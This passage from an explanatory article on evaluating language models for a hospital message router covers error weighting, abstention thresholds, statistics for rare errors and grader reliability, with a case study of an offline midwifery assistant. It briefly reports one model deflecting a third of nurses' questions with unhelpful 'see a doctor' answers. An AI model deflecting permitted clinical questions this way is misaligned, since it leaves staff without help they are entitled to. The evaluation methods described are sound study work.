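| Worst 10% (100 messages) | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| All | −0.34 | −0.17 |

The last row is the negative of the expected cost per message. The choice of *p* matters because the first row can't distinguish between the models, each of which makes at least five serious errors.

*Stochastic dominance* removes the need to choose *p*. One model has first-order dominance over another if, when each model's outputs are sorted from worst to best, its score is at least as high at every position. Anyone who prefers better outcomes would choose it. Neither A nor B has first-order dominance, because B's 30th-worst result is better than A's but B's 100th-worst is worse. Second-order dominance requires only that a model's tail value at risk be at least as high as the other's for every *p*. Anyone averse to risk would choose a model that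 meets this condition.

B has second-order dominance over A when *k* is above the break-even ratio of 2.4. Below 2.4, A is better on average but still has the worse tail, so neither dominates. For a router with only three outcomes, these methods add little information beyond expected cost. They are more useful when outputs vary by small degrees, as scores for offensive language do.

Nitsure and colleagues tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last in the rankings based on stochastic dominance. Win rate records how often a model loses but not how badly, so it can hide a model's worst failures. In their other experiment, five models completed about 20,000 prompts and software scored the results for toxicity. Second-order dominance,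 which gives more weight to the worst outputs, produced the same overall ranking as first-order dominance.

To combine measures that use different scales, the researchers replace each score with its position among all the models' scores. This keeps the order of the scores but loses the distances between them, so a hospital should be careful with this step. If the hospital did this with the 2,000 results from A and B, a correct delivery would score 1, a minor error 0.085 and a serious error 0.019. A serious error would then be only 1.07 times as bad as a minor one, and A would have the better average. The hospital can avoid this by scoring each result according to how bad it judges that result to be. The researchers' significance tests also assume that scores vary continuously, so they don't suit results with only three possible values.

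### When a model should abstain

A model can avoid some errors by abstaining, and the costs determine how confident it should be before it answers. The threshold given earlier, L/(1 + L), comes from scoring a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −*L* and an abstention as 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only when *p* exceeds the threshold. If *t* stands for the threshold, rearranging gives:

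L = t / (1 − t)

A developer who wants answers only when the model is more than 50% confident should therefore set a penalty of 1, as AA-Omniscience's net score does. For a 75% threshold, the penalty is 3.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each test question. The same model could then be best at every threshold, whereas if the model isn't told how cautious to be, no imperfect model will be best for every user. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version by Kalai and colleagues.)

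OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), first reported the SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues later repeated. In it, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, they score −4 and −51 per hundred questions, while a model that never answered would score 0. A developer should therefore also compare both models with the option of using no model.

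Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models more cautious. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers and the break-even penalties below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right / wrong without the check | Right / wrong with the check | Penalty above which the check helps |
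|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it removed between a third and two-thirds of their wrong answers. Telling the models the scoring rule made them abstain more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, with one exception. But without the check, all four still answered too readily when the penalty was 3 or 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A hospital can't assume that a model will be cautious enough just because the instructions state the penalty for an error.

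Two assumptions behind the threshold don't fit a message router. Abstaining is not free, because a clerk has to read the message and the patient waits. Errors also differ in severity, which the formula ignores, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges. The hospital can allow for both by comparing expected costs. The model should answer only if

chance of a minor error + k × chance of a serious error < cost of abstaining

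Suppose the penalty for a serious error, *k*, is 10, and the penalty for passing a message to a clerk is 1, the same as for a minor error. A model is 85% sure that a message belongs in cardiology. If the remaining 15% is the chance that it belongs in chest medicine, the error would be minor because the message would be forwarded. The expected penalty for answering is then 0.15, so the model should answer. If the 15% is the chance that nobody will be able to act on the message, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the model should abstain. The model is equally confident in both cases, so no single confidence threshold would give the right decision in both.

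### One weighted score or several separate figures

Nitsure and colleagues argue that a single combined measure is essential for interpreting and explaining results. Using one also makes people state a trade-off they would otherwise make without noticing. A manager who picks B over C from the table of four models has accepted 58 more minor errors to avoid 3 serious ones. That makes sense on expected cost only if a serious error is more than 19 times as bad as a minor one. If the same manager later turns down a model because a serious error is "perhaps five times as bad", the two decisions are inconsistent, which the manager could see by writing down the value of *k* used in each.

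According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, penalties based on real harm are impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital has less difficulty because it is choosing a model for one role and can find out what happens to its own misdirected messages.

The strongest objection to relying on one score is that many small benefits can offset a grave harm to someone else. A patient whose message disappears gains nothing when 52 other patients' messages are delivered a few hours sooner. A single total also doesn't show the mix of serious and minor errors. If *k* is 10, B's total of 172 equals that of a model with 172 minor errors and no serious ones, though patients and staff would experience the two very differently. NOHARM's weighted F1 has the same drawback because it combines omissions and unsuitable recommendations in one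 figure.

The simple formula also assumes that the hundredth forwarded message does as much harm as the first. Suppose staff can promptly forward up to 100 messages in every thousand, but any more create a backlog that delays everyone. D, with 118 minor errors, would then be much worse than its score suggests. If the hospital also finds C's 11 serious errors unacceptable, B could be the best choice, even though the formula would not favour B at any value of *k*.

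These objections are good reasons to report the number of each kind of error beside the score and to keep a hard limit for harms that no saving of time could justify. They are weaker reasons for having no score, because a committee that compares the separate figures by eye still has to weigh them somehow. If A and B were the only options, a hospital that had settled on a range of 5 to 50 for *k* would choose B throughout that range. If its range were 1 to 5, it would include the break-even ratio of 2.4, and the staff would have to find out more about what happens to lost and forwarded messages before they could use the score to choose.

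## How much testing does a difference in rare errors need?

Every rule for weighing errors starts from counts, and serious errors are the hardest to count reliably because they are so rare. Model B made 100 errors in 1,000 messages, 8 of them serious. Allowing for chance, its true error rate is probably between 82 and 120 per thousand, within about 20% of the measured rate. Its true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 per thousand, from less than half the measured rate to nearly double. A hospital can't avoid the problem by counting small errors instead, because Wang tried to predict serious errors from small ones and failed for most of his models.

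### When a test finds no serious errors

A model that makes no serious errors in a test may still make some in use. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result on *n* messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three*, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. It works well when *n* is above 30. After 300 messages with no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1%.

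That happens to be the limit the hospital considered in the previous section. If a model does make serious errors in the test, the hospital needs more messages to show that the true rate is below the limit:

| Serious errors found | Messages needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 8 | 1,440 |

B's 8 errors in 1,000 messages are therefore below the limit but don't prove that B meets it. Requiring 300 messages without an error would be too strict, though, because a model with a true rate of 8 errors per thousand would pass only about 9% of the time. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to good models.

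The rule also applies to each group of patients separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects of medicines. If only 30 of the 300 messages came from pregnant patients, the model could still be losing nearly one in ten of their messages.

A clean test result, meaning one with no errors, is less informative when the error is rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower of two possible harm rates. It favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 clean prompts in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

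These figures hold only if the test cases are roughly independent. Thirty messages reworded ten times each provide less information than 300 separate messages, because a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too.

### Comparing two models on the same messages

Choosing between two models takes a different calculation from checking one against a limit. The hospital should give both models the same messages and look only at those on which exactly one makes a serious error. Messages that both models handle safely, or that both get seriously wrong, don't show which model is more prone to serious errors. If the models were equally prone to them, each remaining message would be equally likely to count against either one.

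Suppose *b* messages count only against A and *c* only against B. The exact form of *McNemar's test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were really equal:

p-value = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

Here *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. (If *b* and *c* are equal, the p-value is 1.) *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares instructions for sorting documents, uses the exact form instead of the usual approximation because some of its counts are small, as counts of serious errors usually are.

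Assume that A and B never made a serious error on the same message. The table shows the full test and a smaller one with similar error rates.

| Messages tested | Serious errors by A | Serious errors by B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 8 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |

In the full test, equally safe models would produce a split this uneven about once in 2,000 tries, so the evidence against A is strong. In the smaller test, they would do so more than a quarter of the time, so the hospital couldn't rule out luck even though A still made three times as many serious errors as B. It also couldn't conclude that the models are equally safe, because a test of 200 messages would detect a difference as large as the one between A and B only about one time in five.

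Assuming no overlap is the cautious choice. Each model sent 6 messages to a wrong valid department. If those were the same 6 messages, the split would be 24 to 2 and the p-value about 0.00001. Under the no-overlap assumption, some published counts are only weak evidence of a difference. In the respiratory study, the worst model severely under-triaged 8 cases and the best 2, which would give a p-value of 0.11.

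The hospital can estimate in advance how many messages it needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold:

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

In this formula, *d* is the share of messages on which exactly one model makes a serious error, and δ is the difference between the two models' serious error rates. For A and B, *d* is 0.038 and δ is 0.022, so the hospital needs about 600 messages, or slightly more with the exact test. If both models made serious errors a tenth as often, it would need about 6,000.

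Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala calculated that a paired test, in which both models answer the same questions, needs a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than a test with separate samples. Even so, 11 of the 40 gaps between models were too small for the leaderboard to resolve reliably. He also warns that some common sample-size calculators return a figure for separate samples, and that a user who then adjusts it for pairing can end up with half the number of questions required, 515 instead of 1,028 in his example.

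A large test can contain few questions that separate the options being compared. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing video frames on 200 questions. Only 35 questions separated the two methods, with 18 favouring one and 17 the other. With that much disagreement, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 percentage points.

### Searching many categories for a difference

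A hospital that records errors by type, department and patient group could easily have 20 categories. Suppose the two models are equally good in all of them and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A committee that chooses a model based on whichever category differs most will often be relying on a chance difference. It will also tend to overestimate the difference, because the category stood out partly through luck.

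One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 categories, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The difference between A and B in the full test would pass easily, but a split of 6 to 0 in one department, with a p-value of 0.03, would fail.

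For rare errors, this correction can make a test too weak to detect a difference. It is better to name the decisive error category before testing, using the severity ratings staff have already agreed. The hospital then makes one main comparison at the 5% threshold and treats all other differences as leads to investigate.

Testing sometimes reveals an important danger in a category that nobody had named beforehand. If one model loses six messages about medication and the other loses none, the hospital should record that it is now testing for lost medication messages, collect new messages about medication, and test both models on them. The second test can't include the original six messages, because they are the reason for holding it. It should also exclude messages that developers used to adjust a model's instructions, because the adjustments may suit those messages better than new ones.

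A single alarming failure deserves attention even before testing is complete. Kaur points out that a reproducible harmful output shows that a model can produce it, however many other tests the model passes. Such an output may be reason enough to add a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the other model fails less often.

### Adding more dangerous cases

If dangerous messages are rare, the hospital can deliberately collect extra ones to build an *enriched* test set. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with cases from LiveMedBench, a test based on online medical consultations. Only 84 of its 2,666 English cases (3.1%) involved emergency referrals. The study took all 84 and sampled the other topics more thinly, so emergency referrals made up 15.3% of its main sample.

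The error rate in an enriched test is not the rate to expect in use. To convert it, the hospital calculates the rate for each group of cases, multiplies it by that group's share of real messages and adds up the results:

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first group's share of real messages and r₁ is the error rate in that group. Messages that describe several complaints caused most of A's serious errors, so suppose the hospital collects more of those:

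| Type of message | Number in test | Serious errors by A | Serious errors by B | Share of real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several complaints | 600 | 72 | 12 | 20% |
| One complaint | 400 | 3 | 2 | 80% |

A makes 75 serious errors in this test and B makes 14. The converted rate for A is 0.2 × 72/600 + 0.8 × 3/400, or 30 per thousand. For B it is 0.2 × 12/600 + 0.8 × 2/400, or 8 per thousand. These are the same rates as in the ordinary test, but the hospital has observed 89 serious errors instead of 38 from the same number of messages.

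Enrichment can leave too few ordinary messages in the test. One more error by B among the single-complaint messages would raise its converted rate from 8 to 10 per thousand, while one more error among the multiple-complaint messages would raise it by only a third of an error per thousand. The hospital must also choose the extra messages by their content. If it collected messages that A had previously lost, the test would be unfair to A, and reweighting by message type would not correct that.

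Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, provide a real example of the conversion. They wanted to know how many wrong statements an automatic checker had accepted as correct. A second model reviewed 300 accepted statements and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11 disputed statements, of which 3 were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which 2 were wrong. The raw error rate is 5 in 100, but disputed statements were heavily over-represented. The weighted rate is 11/300 × 3/11 + 289/300 × 2/89, or 3.2%. (The researchers write that the raw figure would overstate the rate about threefold, but by their own numbers it is 1.6 times too high.)

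### Answers that change between runs

Most systems choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same message. A test that runs every message once will therefore miss errors that happen only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced a harmful output for significantly more questions than a single sample did.

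A few repetitions are not enough to clear an individual message. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), each model answered every prompt three times, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure. But three clean runs are weak evidence. A message that goes astray 63% of the time would still survive all three runs one time in 20. (The rule of three doesn't work for a sample this small.)

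*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, answered each prompt 20 times, the verdict from a single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. But a majority verdict is the wrong measure for a message router. If a model loses a message in 4 runs out of 20, the majority verdict is "safe", but one in five patients who send such a message will get no reply. The hospital should average the errors over all runs.

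Running 200 messages five times gives a better estimate of what the model does with those 200, but it doesn't show how the model handles complaints that none of them mention. The 1,000 results also can't go into McNemar's test as if they came from 1,000 separate messages.

For very rare outputs, ordinary repetition may be too slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses *importance sampling* instead. The researchers alter the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then give each harmful output a smaller weight to compensate. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce a particular output, that output counts as one fiftieth. The method is similar to using an enriched test set, but it enriches the model's answers instead of the questions. A hospital that can reach a model only through a company's online service usually can't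 use this method.

### Errors that graders miss

More testing won't help if the grading misses the errors that should decide the choice. Medical tests of language models often grade answers with *rubrics*, lists of criteria written in advance, each worth a set number of points. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a dangerous mistake.

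OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and another model inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose, while leaving the rest almost unchanged. Both versions were then scored with the same rubric. The results below are from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
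|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| All 13 types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |

A threshold error is a wrong cut-off for taking some action, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Clinicians reviewed nine examples of dosage errors and nine of threshold errors, with two reviewers per example, and every reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet most of these answers got the same rubric score as the originals. On HealthBench Professional, a related test with far fewer criteria per question, 92.7% of the dosage errors left the score unchanged.

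The rubrics missed these errors because the people who wrote them could not list in advance every number an answer might get wrong. A criterion such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care" catches under-triage, but an answer that gives ten times the correct dose can still meet the criterion "recommends a suitable painkiller". If one model makes more dosage errors than another, rubric scores may hide most of the difference.

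Farrow and colleagues also checked the answers' claims against web searches. On pairs where the rubric had given the original and altered answers the same score, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. The inserted errors were also artificial, and models' natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

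A developer can use this method to test a grader before relying on it. The hospital could take 50 correctly addressed messages, change the department in each to an invented or unsuitable one, and count how many errors the grader catches. Checking names against the hospital directory should catch every invented department, but a judge model given only the message and the answer may well accept an unsuitable one, such as hand surgery for a patient with a numb hand.

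### Errors that graders invent

Graders also report errors that aren't there. Masimov and colleagues studied this in a November 2026 audit of answers about European heart-disease guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each statement against passages from the guidelines. The researchers repeated the process three times with four ways of finding the passages, then examined all 606 cases where the checker had marked a statement wrong on its first pass. A doctor confirmed those they classed as real errors.

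| What the researchers found | Flagged instances |
|---|---|
| The statement was wrong | 284 |
| The statement was right and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The statement was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The statement matched a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were real errors, so a developer who trusted the checker would have counted about twice as many errors as it had actually found. The checker also flagged some statements more than once. Its flags covered 160 distinct statements, of which 59 were wrong.

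In a single run, the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 wrong statements, depending on how it found the passages. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Some of the variation between runs probably comes from the answers, because a new answer may not repeat the same mistake. At the 3.2% error rate among accepted statements, the checker would have let through about 450 wrong ones, more than the 284 it correctly flagged, although the plausible range is wide (95 to 963).

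A second judge model did not solve the problem. It confirmed 82% of the real errors, but also 113 of the checker's 235 false alarms. The researchers describe this judge as independent because it differs from the checker, but it was GPT-5.4, the same model that had written the answers.

As with the brain scans in *Answer or Defer?*, false alarms make up a larger share of positive results when true cases are rare. In an extreme example from *The First Positive* (2022), a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000 wrongly flags one in 13,000 healthy people, and only 4.9% of its positive results are correct.

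Suppose a judge model wrongly marks 1% of the hospital's harmless results as serious errors. It would report about 40 serious errors for A and 18 for B, and more than half of B's would be false. The difference between the models would still be about 22. But if B's wording led the judge to wrongly mark 3% of B's harmless results, it would report about 38 serious errors for B, almost as many as for A.

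Because serious errors are rare, staff can review every one the grader reports. They should also read a random sample of the results it passed, without knowing which model produced them. If they find no missed errors in 300 passed results, the rule of three implies that the rate of missed errors among passed results could still be as high as about 1%.

### Results that depend on a few judgements

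A few judgements can decide a ranking even when the test is very large. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined platforms where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Their main example was Chatbot Arena, which turns the votes into a score for each model. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the scores of two models, the chance that the first one wins a vote is:

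1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

The platform chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Its formula gives a loss to a much weaker model a very low probability, so such a loss lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal. The researchers, mostly at MIT, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. MIT's *Study* (2026), the university's own account of the work, suggests that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes, such as a user clicking the wrong answer. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, was much more stable. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader.

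The finding shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, so a company choosing between them had little reason to care which one was first. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so removing any other two votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader.

The hospital can apply the same check to its own decision by counting how many judgements would have to change before it preferred another model. If a serious error counts 10 times as much as a minor one, A's weighted error total is 340 and B's is 172. Staff would have to reclassify 19 of A's 30 serious errors as minor before A became the better choice. The choice between C and D is much less secure. Their totals are 144 and 138, so reclassifying one of C's 11 serious errors as minor would put C ahead.

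## What have developers chosen in practice?

A few developers have faced a choice like the one between the invented models A and B, and have published the reasons for their decisions. The fullest account comes from a project in Zanzibar, where the developer rejected the more informative of two models because it gave more dangerous advice.

### An assistant for nurse-midwives

In Zanzibar, nurses without full midwifery training care for many women in labour. The guidelines they need are long, and internet connections are unreliable. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on an Android device. A nurse types a question, the software finds the three most relevant passages in 87 guideline documents, and a small language model writes an answer that cites them.

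The model had to fit on the device, which left two Google models of the same size, Gemma 3n E4B and Gemma 4 E4B. Ren tested both on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. A judge model compared each answer with a physician's list of key facts, giving half credit for a fact partly stated. It also rated the harm each answer could do, with "dangerous" meaning that the answer would harm a patient if a nurse followed it as written. Ren also counted deflections, which are answers such as "see a doctor" that give the nurse nothing to do in the meantime.

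| Result on 312 cases | Gemma 4, plain prompt | Gemma 4, deployed prompt | Gemma 3n, plain prompt | Gemma 3n, deployed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts conveyed | 13.9% | 27.9% | 29.7% | 35.1% |
| Deflections | 32.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 31.4% |
| Answers flagged as dangerous | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

With the deployed prompt (the standing instructions sent with every question), Gemma 3n conveyed about 7 more of every 100 key facts than the other model. It also gave twice as many potentially harmful answers, and 11 of its answers were flagged as dangerous, compared with 1 of the other model's. If the two models never both gave a dangerous answer to the same case, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time between equally safe models.

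Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the flagged answers and judged about 10 of Gemma 3n's 11 to be real errors. In one case, a nurse asked how to treat an infection in a jaundiced two-week-old baby, and Gemma 3n recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which can cause brain damage in babies with jaundice. In another, it gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Gemma 4's only flagged answer was standard first aid for a choking child.

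Ren chose Gemma 4, arguing that a model's faithfulness to its sources should come before its general ability where staff work with little supervision. This is close to the strict rule of comparing models on serious errors first and using everything else to break ties.

With the plain prompt, Gemma 4 was safe largely because it gave so little information, deflecting 33% of the questions. The deployed prompt states that the user is a clinician and that every clinical question is in scope, and it instructs the model to give the first steps of treatment before advising a referral. It also permits standard drugs and doses, with a reminder to check the local protocol. This prompt reduced deflections to 3% and doubled the share of key facts, but it also led to about nine more potentially harmful answers. With the same prompt, Gemma 3n's dangerous answers rose from 4 to 11.

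Ren also tried a longer prompt that laid out the steps of a consultation. With it, Gemma 4, the safer model, conveyed 33.8% of the key facts and gave no answers flagged as dangerous. It did better on every measure in the table than Gemma 3n had with the plain prompt.

Twelve flagged answers are not many to base a decision on, so Ren ran a second test. Ren gave each model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and counted answers that contradicted the passages or added clinical claims that the passages did not support. With the deployed prompt, the rate of such answers was 3.3% for Gemma 4 and 6.5% for Gemma 3n. It was 3.7% for Qwen3.5-397B, a model about a hundred times larger.

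Ren's trade-off between helpfulness and safety arose because the model had to run offline on a phone or tablet. With the longer prompt, Qwen3.5-397B conveyed 55.3% of the key facts in the Kenyan cases and gave no dangerous answers, and models of around 30 billion parameters were both more helpful and safer than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A clinic with its own server could therefore have used a larger model and avoided the trade-off.

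Ren also gave up some helpfulness in another part of the design. Gemma 4 conveyed more key facts without the guideline passages (32.8%) than with them (27.9%), and its answers were harmful about as often either way. Ren kept the passages because they let a nurse check each claim against its source.

### Why HealthBench favoured the other model

Ren also ran both models on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Gemma 3n scored 0.110 and Gemma 4 scored 0.038, so a developer who relied on HealthBench would have chosen Gemma 3n.

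The score adds credit for the criteria an answer meets and subtracts penalties for things an answer should not do. Gemma 3n earned more credit (0.289 against 0.221), while the penalties were almost equal (0.367 and 0.373). The penalties stayed between 0.34 and 0.39 for every combination of three models and three prompts, including those that differed most in the Kenyan test. This is probably because a rubric penalises only the mistakes its writers foresaw, as Farrow and colleagues found with inserted dosage errors. In the Kenyan test, the judge had to decide whether each answer could hurt someone, which covers mistakes that nobody had listed.

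The evidence for Ren's choice has serious gaps. No nurse-midwife has used the assistant in practice, because project funding arrived too late for the planned field study. Models produced all the scores, and Ren, who has no clinical training, says the dangerous answers are still awaiting review by a clinician. Claude Opus 4.8 checked only the answers that the first judge had flagged, so both models' counts omit any dangerous answers that judge missed. The tests were in English, but the intended users speak Swahili.

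### Choosing a model to do the grading

Ren also had to choose the judge, and again did not pick the model with the best overall score. A checker can accept a faulty item, which is a *miss*, or reject a sound one, which is a *false alarm*. For Ren's judge, a miss meant marking a criterion as met when physicians had said it was not, and a false alarm meant marking it as unmet when they had said it was met.

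Five candidate models graded 6,853 combinations of answer and criterion that physicians had already marked. The project's companion paper, *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), offers a set of physician labels so that other developers can test their own judges. The last two columns below use 1,000 criteria on which the physicians agreed, 852 of them met and 148 unmet.

| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria recognised | Unmet criteria recognised | Misses | False alarms |
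|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 148 | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 82 | 32 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 66 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 48 | 136 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 45 | 164 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 27 | 255 |

Llama-4 Maverick agreed with physicians most often, but it accepted more than half of the unmet criteria. Its score looks less impressive beside the first row, where a program that always answers "met" reaches 85.2%. That program also scores higher than gpt-oss-120b, the judge Ren chose.

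Ren gave two reasons for choosing gpt-oss-120b. Physicians marked 77% of all the criteria as met, and gpt-oss-120b came closest to that share, 3.8 percentage points below. It also recognised many more unmet criteria than Maverick. The second reason was that gpt-oss-120b is an open model that Ren can run on local machines, so anyone can repeat the grading.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. On the criteria where physicians agreed, the table implies that gpt-oss-120b marked 76% as met, well below the physicians' 85%, while Nemotron-253B marked 86%. When errors are weighted by severity, gpt-oss-120b is the best of the five only if a miss is between about 4 and 6 times as bad as a false alarm. Nemotron is better if the ratio is between about 2 and 4, and gpt-5 is better if it is above 6. A ratio of 5 is reasonable for a medical assistant, but a developer should state it explicitly.

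A model that judges one task well can be a poor judge of another. When Ren tried gpt-oss-120b on the second test, which was to find claims that the guideline passages did not support, it counted refusals and omissions as invented claims. Ren replaced it with two models. The first, Lynx-70B, was meant to catch nearly every unsupported claim, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. The second, gpt-5, then checked each flagged answer and discarded the false alarms.

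A second checker that sees only flagged answers can't find the failures the first one missed. To estimate how many Lynx had missed, Ren had gpt-5 reread 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt. This raised the estimated rate of unfaithful answers with the deployed prompt to 23% for Gemma 4 and 46% for Gemma 3n. Ren set these figures aside because gpt-5 counted sound advice as unsupported whenever it was not in the three passages, which penalised long answers. Ren writes that Gemma 3n remained worse with every prompt, but the published figures for the longest prompt are higher for Gemma 4 (54%) than for Gemma 3n (47%). The models therefore differ clearly in the failures Lynx caught, but how they compare on those it missed is unsettled.

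### Misses and false alarms when faults are rare

The best checker depends on how common faults are. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of models that look for harmful content, uses a formula that works for any checking role:

expected cost per item = π × k × M + (1 − π) × F

Here π is the share of items with a fault, M is the share of faulty items the checker misses, F is the share of sound items it wrongly flags, and *k* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

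Suppose the hospital used Maverick or gpt-oss-120b to check where its router sends messages, and each made errors at the same rates as in Ren's test. Model A makes 30 serious errors per thousand messages, so faults would be about a fifth as common as among Ren's criteria.

| Result per 1,000 items | 148 faults | 30 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick: faults caught | 66 | 13 |
| Maverick: false alarms | 32 | 36 |
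| gpt-oss-120b: faults caught | 100 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b: false alarms | 136 | 155 |
| Value of *k* above which gpt-oss-120b is better | 3 | 17 |

If there were 30 faults, staff using gpt-oss-120b would read 155 false alarms to find 20 lost messages, and staff using Maverick would read 36 to find 13. gpt-oss-120b therefore adds 17 false alarms for each extra message found. The hospital might still prefer it, because a lost message about a stroke is far more than 17 times as bad as a minute spent reading an alert. But someone who thought a miss was 10 times as bad as a false alarm would choose gpt-oss-120b for Ren's task and Maverick for the hospital's.

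*Safety-Flag* reports the same pattern. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when no more than 5% of the content was harmful. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest cost only when harmful content was both common and costly to miss. Qwen2.5-32B was best in most other conditions.

A model can get a high combined score while barely distinguishing notes that contain errors from notes that don't. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. Random guessing would classify both notes correctly in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the models did worse. The three models with the highest F1 on one test set classified both notes correctly in only 4.5% to 5.9% of pairs. A model can reach an F1 of about 0.68 on these notes by giving the same answer every time, so a hospital that chose by F1 would have picked one of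 the weakest checkers.

### Which errors developers of checkers accept

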